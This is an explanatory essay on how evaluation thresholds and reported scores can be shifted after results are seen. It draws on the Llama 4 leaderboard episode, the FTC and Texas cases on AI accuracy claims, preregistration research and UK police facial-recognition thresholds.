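After its 27 private tests, Meta released one model that took second place on the leaderboard. The entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", differed from the Llama 4 Maverick that people could download.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that April, the operator wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. The operator publicly released more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules. Meta hadn't hidden the word "Experimental", but a reader who saw "Llama 4, second place" would have had little reason to suspect that the ranked model was different from the downloadable one.

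In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been "really upset" and had lost confidence in everyone involved.

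LeCun was well placed to hear about this, but he wasn't on the team. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that, by his own account, he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a rival approach. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' failure to reproduce the results. Those differences could explain why the same model scored lower elsewhere, but not the leaderboard entry, which the operator had confirmed was a customised model.

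The episode poses a problem for buyers similar to that of a changed pass threshold, although it didn't involve one. If a developer uses one variant of a model for a programming test and another for a conversation test, every score can be accurate even though no single variant achieves them all. The buyer can download only one variant at a time, and may not be able to download any of those tested.

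### Arena's rules today

Arena's rules are now clearer, but they still allow the practice that Singh and colleagues criticised. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, lets any provider test multiple variants before release, as capacity allows, receive the results privately, and withdraw variants. Once Arena has begun testing a public model, however, it won't pause or stop the test, and it will publish the score.

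The main protection is Arena's "preliminary" label, which it puts on a model's score if the provider tested the model anonymously before releasing it. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released version. Under LMArena's earlier policy, this rule applied only when a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Arena introduced the broader label on 18 September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

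Another Arena rule deals with part of the Llama 4 problem. A provider that wants a ranking for a model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. The policy does not require anyone to publish how many variants were tested, so a reader can see that a score is preliminary without knowing whether the model was the best of two variants or of 40.

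Arena has become more open about changes to its scoring, which it has logged publicly since July 2025. In October 2026, for example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded a new way of deciding whether an AI agent's failed computer command was the agent's own mistake. The old rules had flagged some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. Arena changed the measure after testing, which probably moved some models up or down. But readers can see the date and the reason, and the correction addresses both kinds of error.

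### Workado's 98% and Pieces' one in 100,000

Researchers and leaderboard operators can criticise a claim, but they don't have regulators' power to make a company hand over its test log. In the United States, regulators don't need a special AI law to do this, because general bans on deceptive advertising already cover accuracy claims.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced the federal ban against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised that the tool could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written something. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado hadn't built the underlying model or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and posted it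 online with their test results.

The 98.3% was the students' result for academic text. Workado's customers mostly checked marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Both lower figures were already public, so a customer who knew which model Workado used could have found them.

The FTC also simplified the results. When it announced the settlement in April 2025, one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But the 53.2% is the model's recall, the share of AI-written passages it caught, not its overall accuracy. If half the test passages were AI-written and the accuracy and recall figures came from the same test, the model also correctly identified about 96% of the human-written passages, compared with half for a coin toss. Workado's claim was still far from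 the truth, but a journalist who repeated the FTC's comparison would have made the tool sound worse than it was.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, includes no fine, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. For 20 years, Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. This means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession.

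Workado must also keep the records behind any such claim, including:

- its test protocols and any amendments to them
- its reasons for choosing its methods and measures
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suits the expected use
- its preliminary analyses
- any evidence it holds that contradicts the claim

This list would cover most of the information that the table above shows was lost. Under the same order, the fourth vendor would have to keep the test plan with the 97% threshold and records of the change to 95%, the reason for it and the four lower runs. The FTC can demand these records, but customers can't. In its analysis of the proposed order, the FTC said Workado would have to post a statement of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, but the final order doesn't require this. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center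 for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that a ban on unsupported claims was enough and that independent tests could be part of the evidence.

Texas had taken a different approach a year earlier with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and at least four large Texas hospitals used its products. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, the state's attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and broke Texas consumer protection law.

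A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. If it means 1 in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. Pieces had enough summaries to check, since it had produced more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but reviewing 300,000 of them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. Reviewers would also have to decide which errors are "severe". As with the invented hospital's "material" errors, a narrow enough definition could make almost any rate achievable.

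The settlement, which Texas announced in September 2024, addresses that problem. Pieces must either explain clearly in its advertising what its measures mean or have a third-party auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately.

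A hospital that reads Pieces' definition can judge whether "severe" covers the errors it worries about, but it can't tell whether Pieces wrote the definition before or after counting the errors. Workado's records would show whether it defined its measures before or after testing, but only an investigator could see those records.

### Evidence before the claim

The Workado case involves the legal principle of substantiation, which requires a company to have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC alleged that the 98% figure was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked substantiation when it made the claim. On the second ground, a company can break the law even if its claim later turns out to be true. If Workado had commissioned a test after the FTC contacted it and the detector had scored 98% on marketing copy, its earlier advertisements would still have lacked evidence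 when they ran.

The Workado order requires the company to have evidence each time it repeats a claim. The evidence must also be recent enough, so a result for version 3.1 might not support an advertisement for version 3.2.

A threshold chosen after the test does not fit this scheme well. The fourth vendor lowered its threshold in June. If it began advertising on 1 July, both the score and the lowered threshold existed before the claim, so it has complied as far as timing goes.

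The Workado order requires evidence to be sufficient "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", which here includes the four runs that scored lower. Unless the vendor had improved the software between runs, the claim "96% accurate" would be hard to defend.

The word "passed" is harder to assess. The order covers claims made "expressly or by implication", and most buyers would take "passed" to mean that the software could have failed. It could not have failed if the vendor set the threshold below a score it had already seen. A regulator could therefore argue that "passed" implies a threshold fixed in advance, and that the vendor has no evidence for this implied claim because it is false.

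The vendor could reply that it never said when it chose the threshold, that 96% is above 95%, and that the original 97% threshold was unrealistic given how often experienced clerks disagree. This would be a respectable defence if the vendor had the clerks' results on file, and a stronger one if the advertisement had mentioned the change. The same applies to a measure chosen after testing, such as counting errors by sentence when the plan was to count them by summary.

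The Workado and Pieces cases leave open who would win this argument. Workado used a result from the wrong kind of text, and the dispute with Pieces was about whether its rate was accurate. Both companies settled, so no judge decided at trial how much evidence an AI accuracy claim needs. The settlements bind only the companies that signed them, though other vendors can read them as a guide to what regulators expect.

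Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) told the law firm's clients that the standards for such evidence were still developing. Those standards depend partly on common professional practice, because the Workado order defines reliable evidence by what the relevant profession accepts. As long as AI developers commonly choose thresholds after seeing results, a vendor can argue that it followed normal practice. That argument will weaken if more developers register their thresholds in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o's persuasion tests.

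## Why is a pass worth less if the threshold could move?

A pass is useful to a buyer because good systems pass more often than weak ones. If vendors lower the threshold after seeing their scores, many more weak systems pass but hardly any more good ones, since most good systems would have passed anyway.

Suppose a test has 200 items and a system needs 160 correct answers to pass. In the long run, a weak system gets 75% of such items right and a good one gets 85%. The buyer thinks the system on offer is equally likely to be weak or good.

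If each item is an independent try, the number of correct answers follows the binomial distribution. A system with a true rate of p scores exactly k with probability

C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k)

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items it gets right. Adding this up for every k from 160 to 200 gives the chance of a pass, which is 5.8% for the weak system and 97.8% for the good one. Dividing 97.8 by 5.8 gives about 16.8, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that the system is good. The buyer started at odds of 1 to 1, so the odds are now 16.8 to 1, and its confidence is 16.8/17.8, or 94%.

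Now suppose the vendor will lower the threshold to 154 if the system scores between 154 and 159. Adding up the probabilities of scores from 154 upward gives the weak system a 28.7% chance of passing and the good one a 99.9% chance. The factor falls to 3.5 and the buyer's confidence to 78%.

| What the vendor does | Weak system passes | Good system passes | Factor | Confidence after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
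| Keeps the threshold at 160 | 5.8% | 97.8% | 16.8 | 94% |
| Lowers it to 154 half the times this would help | 17.3% | 98.8% | 5.7 | 85% |
| Lowers it to 154 whenever this would help | 28.7% | 99.9% | 3.5 | 78% |
| Keeps it at 160, but submits the best of 27 variants | 80.2% | nearly 100% | 1.2 | 55% |

A buyer who is told only that a system passed has to apply the lower confidence to every pass from this vendor, even one by a system that scored 170. The vendor's best products therefore lose credibility too, unless the vendor can prove it set the threshold before testing.

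A pass is worth less because the buyer thinks it means a score of at least 160 and doesn't know how far the vendor would have lowered the threshold. If the vendor would have accepted any score, a pass carries no information. The movement alone isn't the problem, since a threshold openly fixed at 154 would have the same pass rates as one that always drops from 160 to 154 when needed.

One simple remedy is to publish the score, so that a buyer can ignore the vendor's threshold and apply its own. In this example, a score of 165 favours the good system by 16 to 1, while a score of 154 favours the weak one by 68 to 1. Even a bare pass of 160 favours the weak system by about 3 to 2. But publishing the score only helps if nobody chose which score to report. The benefits agency's fourth vendor published its 96%, which was the best of five runs.

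A longer test also helps. With 2,000 items, lowering the threshold by the same proportion, from 80% to 77%, lets the weak system pass only about 2% of the time, because luck affects the score less. But adding items doesn't protect against a change of definition, such as the one that cut Augnito's hallucination rate by about three quarters.

The binomial calculation is a simplification because real test items vary in difficulty and often come in related groups. NIST published a more detailed statistical method in February 2026 and illustrated it with 22 language models and three benchmarks. Better estimates of the noise would change the percentages in the table, but a lower threshold would still let more weak systems through.

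### The best of 27

The table's last row is about a vendor that never touches the threshold. It builds 27 variants of its weak system, all equally good, tests each one and submits the highest scorer. (Meta tested 27 variants privately on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.)

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of N has the density N × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(N−1). Here z is the distance from the true level in standard deviations, φ is the normal density, and Φ is the probability of scoring below z. Averaging z over this density gives the expected lead of the winner:

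| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The weak system's average score on the 200-item test is 150, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 6.1 items. The best of 27 scores should therefore be about 162, which is a pass. The chance that at least one of the 27 reaches 160 is 1 − 0.942^27, or about 80%.

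These figures assume that each variant's luck is independent, as it would be if each answered its own 200 items. Variants that all answer the same items share some of their luck, so the gain is smaller. The gain is also partly real if the variants differ in quality. When the true differences between variants are as large as the noise, about half of the winner's lead will remain on a retest. This is one reason Singh and colleagues and the operator of Chatbot Arena could disagree so much about how far the same practice inflated scores.

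To find out how much of the lead is real, the vendor can pick its winner on one set of items and then test that variant just once more, on 200 new ones. If the variants were all weak, the winner's chance of passing the new test goes back to 5.8%. With this retest, trying 27 variants is harmless and probably a sensible way to build a product.

### Why nobody has to cheat

So far the vendor has acted deliberately. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that the same problem arises even when honest researchers analyse their data only once. They were writing about p-values in psychology. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect, and it is valid only if the researcher would have run the same analysis on different data. Researchers who choose a reasonable analysis after seeing the data, but would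 have chosen another reasonable one had the data looked different, have many chances of success even though they run only one analysis.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples resembles an AI evaluation. A study by Petersen and colleagues reported that the link between men's arm circumference and their opposition to redistributing wealth depended on their social status. With the full questionnaire, this pattern wasn't statistically significant in the American data. The researchers noticed that two questions were unreliable for Americans and removed them, and the result became significant. Gelman and Loken thought such decisions might "make perfect sense", but the researchers had made them after seeing the data.

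The invented hospital could do the same. Suppose its model fails, and the doctors reread their definition of a material error and sincerely conclude that it was too broad. If the model had passed, nobody would have reread the definition. The doctors checked only once, but the model could pass under either the original definition or the narrower one. The arithmetic in the table likewise depends on what the vendor would have done with a score of 157, not on its motives.

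People who hear this criticism tend to think they are being accused of trying many analyses and reporting the best one. They reply, truthfully, that they ran only one. In a later post, *People are missing the point on Wansink*, Gelman (2018) worried that talk of cheating leads critics to treat honest researchers as frauds, and leads researchers who know they are honest to assume that their methods must be fine. A vendor's honesty is therefore weak reassurance for a buyer. It is more useful to know what the vendor would have done with a different score, and the only convincing evidence of that is a plan the vendor wrote down before it had a score.

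### D-hacking

Discrimination testing has many forking paths because there are many measures of fairness and many ways to split the data. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) is named after the practice of choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, when it may not be fair to the people it will be used on. As with forking paths, this can be deliberate or accidental.

They demonstrated it with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four common types of model to reduce the gap between the rates at which each gave men and women a positive decision, then measured the gap that remained. They did this ten times, each with a different random split between training and test data. The table compares the average gap with the gap on one of the ten splits.

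| Model type | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one chosen split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was the least fair model by a factor of about two, yet on that one split it looked like the fairest. A lender that used only that split would have picked the least fair model in good faith, and one that wanted to keep logistic regression could have run all ten splits and shown a regulator only that one. The model's accuracy on that split was normal (92.6%, against an average of 92.3%), so no one could have spotted the problem from the accuracy figure.

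A company can also change the measure while keeping the same model and data. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes running a set of fairness measures and reporting only those the system passes. Lenders have plenty of room to do this. Practitioners interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) said that regulators had never told them exactly how to test for disparities, and one said any reasonable method was acceptable. When a model failed by their firm's own measure, many of them would look for a less discriminatory model that performed about as well.

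That search is good, but it is also a best-of-N selection. Black and colleagues recommended that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. A lender could also do a final test of the chosen model on applicants whose data was not used in the search. Language models make the problem harder because they can produce so many kinds of output. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) warned that current tests can let companies deploy systems that are reportedly fair but actually discriminate.

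### Does fixing the plan first change the results?

Medicine has tried declaring outcomes in advance for longer than most fields. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed the large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had declared their main outcome in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publication.

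One clue about the cause is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have made that measure the main outcome after seeing the data, nearly half of the trials might have reported success, which is not far from the old rate.

Other changes may also explain the decline. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that the later trials faced tougher comparisons, since about 60% of the trials in both groups used a placebo. They concluded that they couldn't show that registration caused the decline. Their test of registration is also fairly weak, because they only checked whether a trial was registered before its results were published. Their table shows that 18 of the 25 later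 trials started before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public, so those trials must have been registered when they were already under way.

Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a guideline under which researchers should report every outcome they planned to measure and declare any changes. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the guideline. Researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

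The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. The study shows that undeclared changes were common. It doesn't show whether they usually made the treatment look better, because the team deliberately didn't judge that. Goldacre and colleagues cite some evidence from an earlier review, where the eight studies that had checked found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

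The most striking figures come from psychology, though there is good reason to be careful with them. Some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before anyone collects data and the journal agrees to publish whatever the result. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared how often the main hypothesis was supported in registered reports and in standard papers. *Preregistration in practice* gives their result as 44% for registered reports and 96% for standard papers.

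Part of that gap must come from the promise to publish, since standard papers with negative results often never appear. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt. Lower study quality looks unlikely to explain the gap. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics, and rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty.

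Ordinary preregistration, where researchers file a plan but no journal reviews it or promises to publish, has a more mixed record. Two other studies covered by *Preregistration in practice* found smaller gaps in the share of positive results than Scheel and colleagues did (64% for preregistered studies against 79% for others, and 48% against 66%), and both counted registered reports as preregistered studies. *Preregistration in practice* also compared preregistered psychology studies with others and found larger samples in the preregistered ones, but not a lower share of positive results. So the evidence is much better for plans that someone else reviews and enforces than for plans that researchers only file. A vendor's internal test plan is closer to a plan that is only filed.

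### Pre-specification in AI evaluation

Guidance for AI evaluators now recommends pre-specification, but little of it is binding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice, and defines it as reviewing and approving both the experiments and a draft of the results report before starting to set up the model. Drafting the report that early is useful because the team has to write down what a fail would look like. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that, before deciding on deployment, developers who test their models with simulated attacks register their decision criteria, the harms they will look for, and how rare a failure the test should be able to detect.

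*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out the most detailed protocol, which has six phases. Evaluators set their goals and success criteria, design the test, and write a project plan, which they file in a time-stamped repository. They then collect data, analyse it and write a report that must explain every departure from the plan. They can keep the plan private or share it only with a trusted third party, which matters for companies with trade secrets and for tests of dangerous abilities. The protocol also addresses evaluators who run the test first and register the plan afterwards. This doesn't work if a reviewer can demand even small changes to the plan, because the evaluator has already collected the data under the old one.

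NIST's work is less far along. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST released as a draft for public comment in January 2026, sets out voluntary practices that begin with defining an evaluation's objectives, before running the tests and reporting the results. NIST expects the readers of such reports to include purchasing staff. A second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, followed in August 2026 and has organisations build their tests from their own stated objectives. An organisation that follows either draft will have written down what it wanted to know before it ran the test, but it could still choose the threshold afterwards.

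For dangerous capabilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample passage showing what a developer might commit to. The imaginary developer tells the British and American government testing institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. These include the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and testers getting past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. Such specific conditions would make it hard to call a bad result borderline afterwards.

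Real registrations can be less convincing than they sound. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic AI evaluations, registered its protocol publicly and lists its deviations, which is more than most AI papers do. But it reports registering before posting the manuscript, which, as with the heart trials, doesn't by itself show that the plan came before the results. Buyers should compare the date of a plan with the date of the first test run, not the date of publication.

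*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that venues that publish AI research don't require preregistration. It also cites researchers who found that preregistration caused stress and made projects longer, though they recommended it overall. Those drawbacks will affect a developer that releases a new model every few months more than they affect a university department.

### What if the original threshold was wrong?

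The most serious objection to fixing a threshold early is that people know least about the test then, so they may choose a bad one. In the 200-item example, suppose the vendor fixes the threshold at 140 and never changes it. The weak system then passes 95% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.05. A buyer would be much better off with the vendor that starts at 160 and sometimes drops to 154.

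*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) accepts that the right threshold depends on the setting, but rejects adjusting it once the outcomes are known, because this makes a system look more effective than it is. Both points are right, and clinical trials have a workable way to respect them. Trial statisticians often amend their plans. ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, lets them update the analysis after a "blind review", in which they check the data without knowing which patients received which treatment. They must finalise the plan before anyone unblinds the data. A good amendment is dated and explained, and the final report gives the results of both the original and the new analysis.

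COMPare applied the same principle and counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had declared the switch. Some journal editors didn't seem to know that the guideline allowed declared switches. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after writing its plan, and said so in the paper.

An AI evaluation of a single model has no treatment groups to conceal, so the evaluator stays blind until they see the score. Before then, they can inspect the items, run a small pilot, or ask experienced staff to take the test. The benefits agency's fourth vendor could have learned this way that its 97% threshold was unrealistic. Even after the system has answered, someone who can't see which answers were marked wrong can check the items fairly.

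Suppose a system needs 80% to pass a test and fails with 157 out of 200. A reviewer who hasn't seen the marks then finds that six items have wrong answer keys, and the system lost a point on all six. Without those items, the pass mark is 156 out of 194, so the system passes with 157. The evaluator should report both results, and a buyer would have good grounds to accept the second. The buyer should be more doubtful if the vendor had found the same six errors by checking only the 43 items its system was marked wrong on.

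Sometimes an evaluator discovers a real flaw only because the score looked odd, so a blind review is no longer possible. The evaluator can still correct the threshold, explain why, and retest the system on new items.

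## Who gains when the threshold moves?

The people who can move a threshold usually gain from moving it, and the people harmed by a wrong pass usually have no say in the decision. This helps a buyer predict which way thresholds will move when nobody is checking, though it doesn't mean every change is wrong.

A developer with a launch date loses money immediately if its software fails a test. Suppose the benefits agency's fourth vendor would lose $2 million by delaying its launch a month to fix its software, while launching under a lower threshold would add a 5% chance of a $20 million legal claim. The expected cost of the claim is $1 million, so the vendor gains by lowering the threshold. It gains more if applicants whose benefits arrive late never learn that the software was at fault, because then they can't sue.

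When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer also has to pay for safeguards. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some paying customers, and protecting a model from theft takes staff and slows down research. According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the AI developer Anthropic, safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic publishes its safety goals and grades its own progress partly to counter that pressure.

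Buyers want a demanding threshold before they sign a contract, but afterwards they may want one that the product can pass. If it fails, the official who chose it would have to explain the failure, and replacing it could mean another slow tender.

Operators care about how much output a system gives them. A low operating threshold suits detectives looking for a suspect because they want more possible matches, while a high one suits doctors reading an AI-drafted summary because they want fewer distracting warnings. In both cases, the errors mostly harm other people, such as a stranger who resembles the suspect or a patient whose allergy the system didn't flag.

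An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because a strict auditor may lose the next contract to an easier one. Anthropic recognises this problem in its policy on outside reviewers, where it says it won't choose teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

### What pushes the other way

Liability can lead the vendor to delay instead. If the possible claim were $50 million, its expected cost would be $2.5 million, and delaying would be the better choice. An insurer could have a similar effect by charging more to cover software that had failed its original test plan. But the insurer would have to ask when the vendor set the threshold. If it sees only "passed", it will charge careful and careless vendors the same premium.

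Reputation is also a weak check on a company that lowers an internal threshold, because outsiders usually have nothing to compare the new threshold with. Meta's reputation did suffer over its Llama 4 leaderboard entry, because outsiders could compare the ranked model with the one they had downloaded.

Staff are better placed to notice a changed threshold. Anthropic's policy lets employees report possible breaches anonymously, and to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Before July 2026, every employee with regular clearance received its full risk reports. Now it must share them with at least 200 employees, and the others get a lightly redacted version, so fewer people can spot a problem in the redacted parts. Staff may also own shares in their company, in which case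 they too benefit from a smooth launch.

Fear of liability can make a threshold worse. A vendor worried about lawsuits could have the hospital's summariser highlight every sentence that scores above 0.3 instead of 0.7, so it could always argue that it had warned the doctor. If half of every summary were highlighted, doctors would probably stop paying attention to the highlighting.

### Face searches on the Police National Database

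The clearest documented case of an operator moving a threshold comes from the UK, where police can search about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera. The software scores how closely each stored face resembles it and returns those that score above the face-match threshold. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live scanning of crowds. They run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute.

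The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the version of Cognitec's software that the police were using. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It built a test database from one custody-style photograph of each volunteer and about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph it had left out. In the second group, any face the software returned was a false match.

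| Face-match threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | Asian people | Black women | Black men | White people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% |

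Each column refers to the group of the person police are searching for, but the person harmed is the one the software wrongly returns, who usually belongs to the same group. The false match rate also varied by age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

Whether a lower threshold makes the system more or less biased depends on how you measure bias. At 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women (9.9% against 0.1%). At 0.70, the ratio was only about five (71.6% against 14.9%), but the gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. The "100 times" figure is also unreliable because, if the searches were spread evenly over the volunteers, about 800 were for white women, and 0.1% of those is roughly one false match. The evidence for the broader finding is much stronger, since the difference at 0.80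 between white people and the other two groups was far too large to be due to chance.

The mix of people the police search for also affects who is wrongly returned as a match, and the laboratory found that this mix could matter more than the algorithm's bias. It recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the searches had followed police arrest numbers. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the false top matches, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false top matches.

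On these figures, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. The rate of correct matches is less than two percentage points lower than at 0.80, and the differences in false matches between groups are not statistically significant, though with 60 Black women in the test, this doesn't prove that there is no difference. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but the rate of correct matches differs between groups. The software found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

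These rates don't apply directly to police work. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, but CCTV stills often aren't, and the laboratory warned that police might need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. The real database is also about 100 times larger, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike.

### The threshold goes up and comes down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed the order the following month after forces complained. Wilding and Boffey obtained the internal NPCC documents behind this account for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates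 and the *Guardian*.

The documents show that under the higher threshold the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 3,500 would return one instead of 14,000. The NPCC recorded that the change had greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

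The case for the reversal is reasonable. A search that returns nothing can leave a serious crime unsolved, and a possible match is only supposed to be a lead. The Home Office says a trained operator has to compare the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence before acting on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

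But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only seven percentage points. So most of the results that disappeared may have been false matches, which the higher threshold was meant to remove. Or blurred police images may score lower even when the match is correct, so that the higher threshold also removed many real suspects. A detective whose search came back empty couldn't tell which had happened.

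The police could have tested this by rerunning searches from solved cases, where they already knew who was in the picture, at both thresholds. Wilding and Boffey don't report any such test. They report the number of searches that returned results, which measures how much the system produced, not how often it was right. Someone who wanted to keep the higher threshold could have used the same number as evidence that it worked.

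The people affected weren't part of the decision. A false match wastes some of the force's time, but it can make the person in the photograph a suspect, and that person may never learn why the police came. Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told them that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted the bias.

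### What the public heard

A government statement on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page says that ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, and that the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication that October. The Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025, the day it opened a consultation on using facial recognition more widely. By then it was heavily committed as a buyer. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that it had spent £12.6 million on the technology in the previous year and budgeted another £6.6 million.

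In its summary, the Home Office wrote that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups. It listed responses including reissued training, new equality assessments and a replacement algorithm, but left out the threshold increase and its reversal. The public learned of both changes from Wilding and Boffey about a week later.

The Home Office and the NPCC also refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police were using. According to the summary, the software at the police's setting found the right person in over 99% of the laboratory's searches where that person was in the database. The laboratory got rates that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that the police's threshold was in that range, where the differences between groups are large.

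Several oversight bodies objected to learning so late. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said it was "more by luck than design" that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case.

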